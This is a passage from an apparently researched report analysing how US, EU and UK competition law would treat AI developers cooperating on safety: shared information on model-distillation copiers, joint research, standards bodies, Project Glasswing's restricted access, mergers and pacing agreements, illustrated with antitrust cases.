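A company can copy much of what an AI model does by sending it a huge number of questions and training a cheaper model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, declined to comment on that effort but said his staff monitored collaboration in AI.

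A week later, in a memo quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of disguised accounts to copy American models on an industrial scale. He promised to help companies coordinate against these groups. The memo doesn't change the law, though it may make a federal lawsuit less likely.

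The companies have both a safety and a commercial reason to cooperate here. A copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, and it is also a cheap competitor.

The Supreme Court allowed something similar in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Cement makers promised building contractors a fixed price for all the cement a particular job required. Some contractors signed up with several makers for the same job, then took the full amount from each if the market price rose. The makers shared details of these contracts so that each could refuse deliveries it didn't owe. The Court held that they could lawfully exchange information to protect themselves from fraud. In 1978 it refused to extend that reasoning to makers of gypsum board who had phoned each other to check prices.

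AI developers can therefore make a good case for telling each other which accounts seem to be copying their models. The risk rises if they also agree to cut those accounts off, because that would be a joint refusal to deal with a customer, who may also be a competitor. They could not excuse the agreement by saying that the copying was illegal, since the Supreme Court rejected that excuse from the Indiana dentists. Each developer should decide for itself whom to block.

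It is unclear whether the 2015 Act protects this exchange. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use, and a copier that pays for ordinary accounts and asks many questions may be doing only that. A copier that steals passwords is much more clearly a threat. Daniel thinks the Act's definitions arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would add distillation attacks to them.

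### Joint safety research

Suppose a study of why models deceive people would cost $6 million and be worth $4 million to each of three developers. None of them would pay for it alone, but each would gain from it if they split the cost and paid $2 million apiece. Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, argues in *Joint Public Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission* that companies do too little basic research unless they can share the cost, because a company usually can't capture all the benefits. He thinks the agencies should presume that joint AI research helps competition if the members stay free to compete in selling products.

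In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. The antitrust risk was low because the models were already on sale, so neither company learned much about the other's plans. Felstead considers the use of released models a shortcoming, since tests of unreleased models could find problems before the public is exposed to them. But such tests would also reveal each company's next product to its rival, unless the testers withheld their findings from colleagues in product development.

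The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gave joint research and development some antitrust protection. A 1993 amendment added joint production and gave the law its present name, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Any joint venture that the Act covers automatically qualifies for judgment under the rule of reason, so courts can't treat the venture as illegal per se.

The members can also limit the damages they might owe, but they have to notify the government:

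1. They sign a written agreement to form the venture.
2. Within 90 days, they tell the Justice Department and the FTC who the members are and what the venture is for.
3. The government publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, its official journal.
4. If new members join later, the venture reports the change within another 90 days.

A plaintiff who successfully sues over conduct described in the notice recovers only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. The developer in the earlier example, whose subscribers lost $120 million, would owe about that much instead of $360 million. The limit also applies to claims under similar state laws. If a plaintiff brings a frivolous claim and loses, the court can make the plaintiff pay the defendants' legal fees.

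The venture does not receive government approval and can still be unlawful. Holland & Knight describe the Act's protection as partial. It doesn't cover members who divide up markets or exchange price, cost or marketing information that the research doesn't require. It also excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the limits are reasonably needed to prevent misuse of the venture's secrets.

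This last exclusion matters most for pacing. If three developers set up a joint safety lab and agree not to start large training runs until the lab finishes its work, the Act protects the lab but almost certainly not the agreement to wait. An agreement to end their separate safety research would be excluded too. The Justice Department accused the carmakers of something similar, saying they had stopped competing to develop pollution controls.

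### Common tests and standards

A shared test can help buyers tell a safe model from a risky one, as a label can for heaters. Abbott lists areas where AI companies may need common methods, including attacking models to test them, reporting incidents and checking security. He points out that almost every standard affects product design, so this effect alone doesn't make a standard anticompetitive.

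The antitrust risk of a shared safety standard is low if each developer remains free to sell a model that fails the test. If the developers agree that nobody will train or sell such a model, the standard limits output and raises the same antitrust problems as a joint pause.

A standard can also harm competition if companies use it to keep out a rival. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of competing burners, tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. It twice refused to approve Radiant's ceramic burner for heating homes, and the utilities then refused to supply gas to anyone who used one. Radiant said its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, and that its competitors had influenced the tests. The lower courts dismissed the case because Radiant hadn't alleged harm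 to the public at large. The Supreme Court held that Radiant didn't need to, because alleging a joint refusal to supply gas for the burner was enough to state a claim.

The Court did not decide whether the burner was safe or whether the tests were unfair. The seal was so powerful because the utilities refused to supply gas for burners without it, and a burner is useless without gas. Cloud companies could have the same effect if they agreed not to host any AI model that lacked a certificate from a body their own AI businesses helped to run.

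In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), two volunteers misused a standard without changing it. The society publishes a safety code for boilers. McDonnell & Miller dominated sales of a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel, a newcomer, sold a version with a short time delay and won over an important customer. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the society's relevant committee. He and the chairman helped write a letter asking the society about such delays, and the society gave the letter to the chairman to answer. The reply implied that a device with a delay was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

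The Supreme Court held the society liable even though it had gained nothing, because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. An AI standards body could face the same liability if it let an employee of a leading developer decide whether a newcomer's safeguards met the body's standard.

The steel companies in *Allied Tube*, the electrical conduit case, used a vote instead. An expert panel of the National Fire Protection Association had approved plastic conduit, but the steel interests recruited 230 people who helped vote it down, 394 to 390. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The steel companies said they were worried about fire and toxic fumes, and they had broken none of the association's rules. The jury still awarded the plastic conduit's maker $3.8 million in lost profits, before trebling.

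In 2004 Congress extended the research Act to organisations that develop standards. Courts judge these organisations' standards work under the rule of reason, and an organisation owes only actual damages if it notifies the government within 90 days of starting the work. To qualify, it must write voluntary standards by consensus through an open process, with a balance of interests and a right of appeal. The extension doesn't protect the companies that take part. In a case like *Allied Tube*, it could help the fire association but not the steel makers.

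This is a problem for the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. Their model is the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A federal agency supervises the brokers' organisation, as Brookings notes. The AI companies intend to start without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027 at the latest, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If the three companies controlled the votes, the body would struggle to show a balance of interests. It would have a better chance if smaller developers, customers and independent experts had real power. Even then, the three companies could still face treble damages for their own conduct.

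### Pooled evaluators and computing power

Safety tests can require a lot of computing power and scarce expertise. Felstead suggests that developers could share computing facilities for safety work, which would help smaller companies run tests they couldn't otherwise afford. A shared pool of evaluators could also help them. Competitors can generally share a cost with little antitrust risk if they end up producing more and don't also coordinate what they sell.

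The legal danger is in excluding a rival that needs the pool. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a bulk-buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops expelled one member without a hearing, though that shop could still buy supplies elsewhere. The Supreme Court refused to condemn the expulsion under the per se rule because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something a shop needed to compete.

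An AI developer might not have that option. If large customers bought only models certified by one pool of evaluators, a developer shut out of the pool would lose those customers however safe its model was. The pool could still refuse a company for a good reason, such as the company's unwillingness to pay its share or keep test questions secret.

Limiting access can raise this problem even when the reason is safety. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others early use of its Mythos model to find and repair weaknesses in software. That month Madhavi Singh, who writes on antitrust, warned that the coalition could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Companies outside the project might well complain that their rivals could fix their software first. Anthropic could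 reply that wider access would also have helped attackers, and that a company is usually free to choose its customers. Its position would be much weaker if the companies in the project had decided together which of their competitors to leave out.

Pools also need limits on what their members agree about. Developers that share computing power for safety tests don't need to agree on how much each will use to train its commercial models. Developers that share evaluators don't need to promise not to hire each other's staff, and such a promise would restrict competition for workers.

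### The missing guidelines

Until December 2024, companies could check a joint project against guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC had issued in 2000. Besides applying the 20% market-share presumption described earlier, the agencies would not normally object to joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have met this test for a joint safety project if, say, Meta, SpaceXAI and one other developer had been able and willing to do comparable work.

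The agencies withdrew the guidelines partly because they did not address new technologies such as AI. They left the 2014 cybersecurity statement in place, but FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak complained in her dissent that they offered no replacement for the guidelines. The withdrawal didn't make any project illegal, because the guidelines had never bound the courts, but it left companies without an official account of how the agencies would judge a new project.

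On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public for advice on new guidance. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and in September Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was considering guidance specifically on AI safety. No replacement seems to have appeared by the end of November. That month, most experts in the Chamber's survey on AI safety cooperation opposed an antitrust exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would be useful.

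For now, a developer that wants an official opinion has to ask for one. Woodward said in September that anyone at a frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", and the developer can also request a business review letter. According to a Mondaq article, courts may find agency guidance persuasive in suits by private plaintiffs and states, but some plaintiffs are likely to sue over safety measures anyway.

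## What if the strategy relies on one dominant developer?

Some safety plans depend on having fewer competitors rather than on better cooperation among them. A careful developer might build a large enough lead to slow down without losing it. The leading developers might merge, or one might stop competing late in the race and help another. A government might combine the work into a single project. A lead won by a better product is lawful, but the other plans can conflict with antitrust law.

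### Winning a lead and spending it on safety

Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of its nearest rival. It can spend six of those months testing its next model and fixing the faults it finds, and still release first. It can do this without an agreement with other developers, so section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply.

Section 2 could apply only if the developer had monopoly power or came dangerously close to having it. Courts have no fixed threshold for monopoly power. In a 1945 case about aluminium, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough, 60 or 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly too little. A developer can be well ahead technically with a share far below 90%. Even if a better model had won the developer 90% of customers, Section 2 would allow it to slow down, because delaying its own product gives rivals a chance to catch up.

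The leader risks breaking the law if it protects its lead by shutting out rivals instead of improving its own product. For example, it may reserve the computing power it expects to use, but paying cloud companies to turn rivals away would deprive those rivals of something they need. Contracts that forbid large customers to use rivals' models could have the same effect. Selling below cost until rivals run out of money can also be illegal, though under *Brooke Group* the plaintiff must show that the leader could expect to recover its losses later.

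A leader might believe that its rivals are careless and that cutting off their supply of chips would make everyone safer. This is the same argument the engineers made, and a court would probably reject it. The leader can use its lead to develop its own AI more carefully, but not to exclude careless companies from the race.

Contracts for computing power deserve particular care because the leading developers depend on a few cloud companies. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), an FTC staff report, examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. Microsoft reportedly invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. The developers had to spend much of this money on their investors' cloud services. The investors received large stakes, some rights to revenue and, to varying degrees, exclusive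 rights and a say in the developers' decisions.

The staff thought a cloud company might limit computing power for its partner's competitors, or use what it learned about its partner's technology to build competing models. Google, for example, both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

The staff did not say that any of this was illegal, and the companies' evidence only ran to September 2024. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), who has since become the FTC's chairman, supported publishing the study but called the chapter on possible effects speculation and advised readers to skip it. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) considers the study's significance uncertain under the Trump administration. Still, the study shows where a plaintiff would look. A developer can more easily defend a guaranteed supply of chips for itself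 than a right to stop its cloud partner from supplying others.

### Withholding a dangerous model

A leading developer may also decide that a finished model is too dangerous to release. If it withholds the model from everyone, it makes no agreement and favours no one. Giving the model only to selected companies is more complicated, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows.

Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the public release of Mythos because it said the model could find and exploit thousands of unknown flaws in almost all major operating systems and web browsers. More than 40 organisations joined a project that gave them early access. A small security company left out of the project might complain that Anthropic had a duty to supply it with the model, or that the members had agreed to exclude it.

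American law rarely requires even a monopolist to deal with a rival. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. When Highlands refused a lower share of the revenue, Aspen Skiing ended the arrangement and then would not sell Highlands its lift tickets even at the full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a jury's award to Highlands because Aspen Skiing had given up profitable sales to hurt a smaller rival and had no convincing business reason to do so.

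The Court read that exception narrowly in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A telecommunications law required Verizon to share New York's local telephone network, which it owned, with rivals. A customer of one rival claimed that Verizon was filling the rival's orders badly to drive customers away. The Court found no antitrust violation and described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability under section 2. Verizon had never chosen to sell this access, so refusing it did not show that Verizon was sacrificing profit to harm a rival. The Court also worried that forced sharing could discourage investment and make collusion easier.

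The excluded security company would probably lose a similar claim. It would have to show that Anthropic had monopoly power, and it had no earlier arrangement for Anthropic to break off. Its case would be stronger if Anthropic had sold the model to every security company for a year, launched its own security product, and then cut off only the companies that competed with it. If Anthropic instead withdrew the model from everyone after discovering a danger, the facts would be nothing like those in *Aspen Skiing*.

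The claim that the members agreed to exclude outsiders is more serious. Singh makes it in an April 2026 article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. She argues that the project is clearly joint conduct and a court could treat a joint decision to exclude other companies as illegal per se. For example, Google can secure its browser early, while smaller competitors have to wait. CrowdStrike, a large security company, is a member, but smaller security companies are not. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle are not members either, and Singh found it unclear how anyone had decided which companies maintain critical infrastructure.

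But if Anthropic picked the members itself and signed a separate contract with each, the members have not necessarily agreed with one another to exclude anyone. A promise among them to keep repairs from outsiders would be much better evidence for a plaintiff.

Singh also worries about what the members tell each other, since the group includes direct competitors such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The 2015 cybersecurity Act would protect some of their exchanges about software flaws, but not discussions of new products they planned to build with Mythos.

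A plaintiff could also argue that the danger was an excuse. Singh points out that OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it might be too dangerous, and that the large-scale harm never came. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, concedes that this was "a misplaced worry". An honest mistake is not an antitrust violation, but a developer that withholds a model should keep the test results behind that decision.

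Singh recommends that the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. In its review, the department could limit what they share and how long their exclusive access lasts, and check that they use the model only to secure their systems. She notes that the department quickly issued several such letters during the Covid-19 pandemic to medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate on protective equipment and medicines. A letter would be especially useful because an emergency may at first justify giving some companies early access, but that justification weakens as they finish their repairs.

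### Merging the leaders

A merger would end the race between the companies involved, but it has to comply with section 7 of the Clayton Act. Enforcers start by measuring concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with many small firms scores close to zero, as the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page explains. A hypothetical market in which four developers hold 35, 30, 20 and 15% would score 2,750.

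| Market | Shares (%) | Sum of squares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any merger | 35, 30, 20, 15 | 1,225 + 900 + 400 + 225 | 2,750 |
| Two largest merge | 65, 20, 15 | 4,225 + 400 + 225 | 4,850 |
| Two smallest merge | 35, 35, 30 | 1,225 + 1,225 + 900 | 3,350 |

Under the 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. They also presume harm if the merger raises the index by more than 100 and gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. A merger of the two largest developers would meet both tests, since it would raise the index by 2,100 and create a firm with 65% of the market. The companies may rebut either presumption, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's summary, *The Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department Release Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*.

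The index is at least 2,500 in any market with four firms, so almost any merger between frontier developers would raise concerns. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If the leader, with 35% of the market, bought a newcomer with 2%, the index would rise by 140, enough for the presumption.

The guidelines date from the Biden administration, but the agencies kept them when President Trump returned to office, according to Global Legal Post. They don't bind courts, and the developers could argue for a broader market in which their shares are smaller. That argument worked for Getty Images and Shutterstock, the two largest stock-photo companies. Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the Justice Department cleared their merger without conditions in February 2026, partly because AI image generators now compete with them.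 To make the same argument, frontier developers would need to name an outside competitor of similar strength.

A safety benefit would be a weak answer to the presumption. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court said that a merger that may substantially lessen competition is not saved by "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". The developers could argue that combining their safety teams would produce better models for customers, but enforcers would ask why they couldn't set up a joint safety lab and remain separate companies.

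Merging developers could also claim that one of them is a failing firm that would leave the market anyway. That firm must face a grave probability of failure and have little or no hope of reorganising through bankruptcy, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). It must also look seriously for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. In 2026 a struggling Ohio hospital abandoned a sale to a large local competitor after the FTC urged it to look further, and found a buyer from outside the area. FTC leaders warned that "financial distress is not a blank check", as Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026) reports. A developer that has fallen behind but can pay its bills isn't failing. If it runs out of money, a company without a frontier model might be willing to buy it.

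Federal approval might not be enough either. The Justice Department did not challenge Nexstar's purchase of its competitor TEGNA, but several states and the television provider DIRECTV persuaded a court to stop the two broadcasters from integrating, even though the deal had closed, according to Mondaq's *US M&A Activity* (2026). States could do the same to a merger of AI developers that the White House supported.

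Some AI companies have combined without a conventional merger. An established company hires a start-up's founders and technical staff and takes a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Nvidia announced a $20 billion deal of this kind with the chip start-up Groq. Many of these deals don't have to be reported to the agencies in advance, but they can still be unlawful. Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC was examining whether companies were using the structure to avoid notification. Such a deal between two leading frontier developers would be very unlikely to escape attention.

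### When one developer stops competing and helps another

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it, which would end the race in a different way. The typical trigger it gave was a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

The legal risk comes mainly from the assistance. Suppose OpenAI offers its engineers, chips and unreleased models to a rival, and the rival accepts on the understanding that OpenAI will close its own frontier programme. The two companies now have an agreement under section 1, and one of its terms is that a competitor leaves the market.

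The Supreme Court considered a similar bargain in *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990). Two companies had competed to sell courses for Georgia's bar exam, which people must pass to become lawyers there. One then agreed to stop competing in Georgia and to assist its rival by licensing its materials and trade name to it for a share of the revenue. The rival agreed not to compete elsewhere. The price soon rose from $150 to more than $400. The Court held that the agreement was unlawful on its face.

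OpenAI might distinguish its case by taking no payment and pointing to the danger of a race. But customers would still lose a competitor, and a court applying the per se rule might not hear evidence about the danger. OpenAI would be safer if it closed its programme independently and published its safety research for everyone. It could also help with safety testing through a joint research venture while it kept competing, though that wouldn't fulfil the charter's promise to stop competing.

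The clause may matter less now. It was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) points out that the principles Altman published that April contain no promise to step aside. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That would avoid leaving the market to one company, but if the developers agreed to wait for each other, the result would again be a joint pause.

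A government-run project would raise fewer problems if the government hired the researchers and bought the computing power itself, because federal agencies are immune from antitrust suits. The risk is higher if the developers form a consortium with only official encouragement. Each company could sign its own research contract with the government and keep selling its models. But if the companies agreed with each other to close their separate programmes, they would need an antitrust exemption.

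### Would the market produce one leader anyway?

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it more cheaply than several could. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable AI models tends toward natural monopoly, because a model costs a great deal to train and very little to run for each additional customer.

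For example, suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and $20 a year to run for each user, and the market has 500 million users. If one developer serves them all, its cost in the first year is $40 per user. If four developers each train such a model and each serve 125 million users, the cost is $100 per user, because the three additional training runs cost $30 billion. It is also hard for newcomers to enter because talent, data and computing power are scarce and the first developer has an advantage.

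Vipra and Korinek see a possible safety benefit in concentration, because competition may push developers to release models sooner and spend less on safety. If one owner held all ten balloon companies in the earlier example, it would pay for every inspection without needing an agreement, because it would bear the whole loss from a crash. But this only gives the owner a reason to prevent its own losses, so a monopolist still has too little reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers. It also has less reason to fear that dissatisfied customers will leave.

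A single widely used model creates another danger, since one fault could affect much of the economy at once. Vipra and Korinek therefore want antitrust authorities to keep the market open to newcomers, rather than leaving a dominant developer to regulate itself. They also think regulators may need to treat the leading developers like public utilities, with rules on safety, quality, access and price.

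The theory has held up only partly. In mid-2023 OpenAI was the clear leader, and Vipra and Korinek expected the market to settle with one or a few producers of leading models. By September 2026 the subscribers' suit named four competing developers, so the market was concentrated but had not become a monopoly. One plausible reason is that very rich companies were willing to fund several expensive training programmes at once. The three partnerships in the FTC study alone involved more than $20 billion. If training costs keep rising and investors lose patience, some of these developers could still drop out.

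Even if AI development were a true natural monopoly, some routes to a single developer would still be illegal. A developer may lawfully outlast its rivals because its costs are lower. But if the two largest developers merged to save the cost of a $10 billion training run, they would have to show that customers would benefit from the saving, and a merged company with 65% of the market would have less reason to pass it on.

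The companies no longer say they want a single winner. In September 2026, Altman wrote that no single lab should accumulate outsized power, according to the Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* described competition as a way to prevent concentrated power and called for many successful companies working to common safety standards. A developer has an obvious interest in saying this while the FTC is investigating it, but the statement would be awkward for OpenAI to explain if it later tried to merge with a rival.

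## How do the rules differ in Europe, the United Kingdom and China?

The leading American developers sell their models in many countries, and a country's competition law usually covers any agreement that affects its market. If the United States allowed developers to slow down together, European and British authorities could still take action against them, and Chinese authorities might try to do the same.

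### Why an American waiver would not be enough

In 1984 the European Commission, the EU's main competition enforcer, fined wood pulp producers from countries including the United States, Canada and Finland for coordinating the prices they charged European customers. Some of the American producers belonged to an export association that a US statute exempted from American antitrust law. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law still applied because the producers had carried out their agreement by selling in Europe. It saw no conflict with the American statute, which allowed companies to form export cartels but did not require them to. The Court later annulled most of the price-fixing findings for lack of evidence, but it did not change its ruling on jurisdiction.

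An American waiver that merely permits a pacing agreement would be no defence in Europe. Developers would have a better argument if an American statute required them to slow down. Leaving Europe out of the agreement wouldn't solve the problem, because delaying a training run delays the model everywhere.

Hua and Belfield note that EU law can apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU or some other effect on EU trade. British law has a similar reach, and the EU and British competition authorities may soon work together more closely. Mayer Brown's *Formalising The Familiar* (2026) describes an agreement, published in October, under which they will notify each other of investigations that affect the other side's important interests and may coordinate parallel cases. The agreement was not yet in force in early November.

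### What EU law prohibits

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which closely describes a pacing agreement.

A restriction by object is so likely to harm competition that the authority need not prove any actual effect. This resembles the American per se rule, except that the companies may still try to justify the agreement. A concerted practice can be looser than an American conspiracy. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court of Justice held that a single meeting could be enough to establish a concerted practice. If AI developers compared training schedules at one meeting and stayed active in the market, a European authority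 could presume that they had used what they learned.

The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Suppose a developer earns €1 billion a year from the affected services in Europe and joins a pause for a year. Under the Commission's guidelines, the basic fine would be at most 30% of those sales plus a one-off charge of up to another 25% of them, for a total of €550 million. If the developer's worldwide turnover is €4 billion, the 10% limit caps the fine at €400 million. If it belongs to a group with a turnover of €400 billion, the limit is €40 billion, so it doesn't reduce the fine.

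Customers can also sue, but EU law lets them recover only their actual loss and interest, not treble damages. Britain allows very large group claims, though these can settle for far less than the amount claimed, as when the £14 billion claim against Mastercard settled for £200 million in 2025.

Article 102 prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, even if it acts alone. Its examples of abuse include "limiting production, markets or technical development to the prejudice of consumers". In *Porto di Genova* (1991), the Court of Justice gave the example of a dock monopoly that refused to use modern technology, which raised costs and caused delays. A dominant AI developer that held back a better model could therefore face a claim in Europe that American law would hardly recognise. The risk is probably small. *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* (Caffarra, 2024) points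 out that European authorities must first prove significant market power, and that they rarely bring cases about exploiting customers rather than excluding rivals.

A dominant developer would take a larger risk by trying to push careless rivals out of the market. Hilti, a dominant maker of nail guns, had obstructed sales of other companies' nails and defended this by arguing that those nails were unsafe. An EU court rejected the defence in *Hilti v. Commission* (1991), saying it was not a dominant company's job to eliminate products that, "rightly or wrongly, it regards as dangerous". Britain had safety laws and officials to enforce them, and Hilti had never asked those officials to act.

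### Would a pacing agreement meet the four conditions for an exemption?

Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
3. It contains only restrictions that are indispensable to the benefit.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

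Companies must judge for themselves whether they meet all four conditions, and prove it if anyone challenges them. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, writes that Europe has no waiver because the Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. That is broadly right, but developers could still ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it gave drug makers a comfort letter so that they could coordinate supplies of scarce hospital medicines.

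**Progress.** Joint safety research would easily meet this condition. A pause produces nothing on its own, so the developers would need to name the safety work that the extra time makes possible and estimate how much it lowers the risk, because their sincere belief that it helps would not be enough.

**Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefits.** The agreement must leave customers in the affected market no worse off overall. The delay in the earlier example would fail this test because it cost customers $1 billion and spared them only $200 million of the $5 billion in harm it prevented.

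If the danger is death, however, a tiny reduction in risk could be enough to compensate subscribers. Suppose a pause costs each subscriber €30 in delayed improvements, and an authority values preventing one death at €3 million. Lowering each subscriber's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is then worth €30, and any larger reduction would leave subscribers better off. The developers would struggle to prove even that small a reduction, because experts' estimates of the danger differ by far more than 1 in 100,000.

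**Indispensable restrictions.** The Commission would ask why each developer couldn't slow down alone, as the subscribers would in an American court. It would also ask why existing law doesn't solve the problem. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. But Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market. Since the attack on Hugging Face came from a test, developers could say that a pacing agreement fills a gap in the law. They would still have to show that no restriction milder than a limit on training would fill it.

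**Remaining competition.** Four developers that paused large training runs could still compete on price, reliability and features. The Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors also accept that an agreement can be allowed despite a temporary loss of competition if competition recovers afterwards. A pause would be harder to justify if it were open-ended or also bound newcomers. Huijts thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible, as long as they don't stop other companies from entering the market or growing.

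A pacing agreement would most likely fail on the consumers' share or on indispensability.

### Restrictions that serve a public aim

The Court of Justice has also allowed some restrictions without applying the four conditions. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar association had banned lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that this limited production and technical development, because a joint firm might offer clients something new. It then asked whether the restriction was inherent in pursuing a legitimate aim and went no further than necessary. It found that the bar could reasonably consider the ban necessary to keep lawyers independent and protect clients' secrets, so the ban did not infringe Article 101(1).

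In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the Court applied the same test to sport. Two long-distance swimmers tested positive for nandrolone, a steroid, and challenged their suspensions under competition law. The Court held that anti-doping rules need penalties to work, and that the swimmers had not shown that the permitted level of nandrolone was too low.

This line of cases is more promising for safety than anything in American law. The US Supreme Court refused to consider the engineers' claim that competition endangered the public, whereas the European test starts with the public aim and does not require the benefit to reach customers. However, in three sports cases decided on the same day in December 2023, including *European Superleague*, the Court of Justice held that the test does not apply to restrictions by object. If a court classed a pacing agreement as one, the developers could defend it only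 under the four conditions of Article 101(3). The test also developed from rules that professional and sporting bodies made for their members, so it might suit an industry standards body but fits a private contract between four companies poorly.

The Court can be strict about evidence too. In *API* (2014), it examined minimum charges that a body made up mainly of industry representatives had set for Italian road haulage. Italy argued that hauliers would neglect safety if prices fell too low. The Court found that Italy had not shown any link between the charges and safer roads, and that rules on working hours, rest and vehicle inspections would do more for safety. AI developers would likewise need to show how slower training makes models safer and why direct safety rules would not be enough.

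### The carmakers that agreed not to compete on clean exhaust

In July 2021 the Commission fined two German carmakers €875 million for restricting technical development. The case concerned a system that sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

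Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings from 2009 to 2014. They agreed on tank sizes for AdBlue, a fluid used to clean diesel exhaust, and on how far a car should travel between AdBlue refills. They also shared their estimates of average AdBlue consumption. Each could then be confident that its rivals would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology to do so was available.

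The Commission treated this as a restriction by object. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because this was the first cartel it had punished solely for limiting technical development. The companies admitted the infringement as part of a settlement, unlike the American carmakers in the earlier smog case.

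The Commission objected to only some of the companies' cooperation. It told them that they could standardise the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop software for dosing it, none of which stopped a company from building a cleaner car.

AI developers could argue that a pacing agreement is meant to protect the public, whereas the carmakers agreed to do less for public health. But the Commission could still condemn a pacing agreement because it also limits technical development. A common safety standard would raise the same concern if developers agreed not to exceed it. Even sharing how much each developer plans to spend on safety could be risky, because every developer could then stop at the minimum.

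### The Chicken of Tomorrow

Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and processors agreed that by 2020 supermarkets would replace their ordinary chicken meat with meat from birds that grew more slowly and had somewhat more space. They called the plan the Chicken of Tomorrow. In January 2015 the Dutch competition regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), concluded that the agreement restricted competition and did not qualify for an exemption.

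The ACM accepted that better animal welfare could count as a benefit, and measured it by what shoppers would pay. Researchers asked people to choose between packs of chicken with different prices and welfare features. From the answers, they estimated that shoppers would pay 68 cents more per kilo for the animal welfare measures and 14 cents for the environmental and health measures, or 82 cents in total. But the measures would cost €1.46 per kilo, so shoppers would lose 64 cents per kilo. The regulator also doubted that the agreement was necessary, because a supermarket could sell better chicken on its own.

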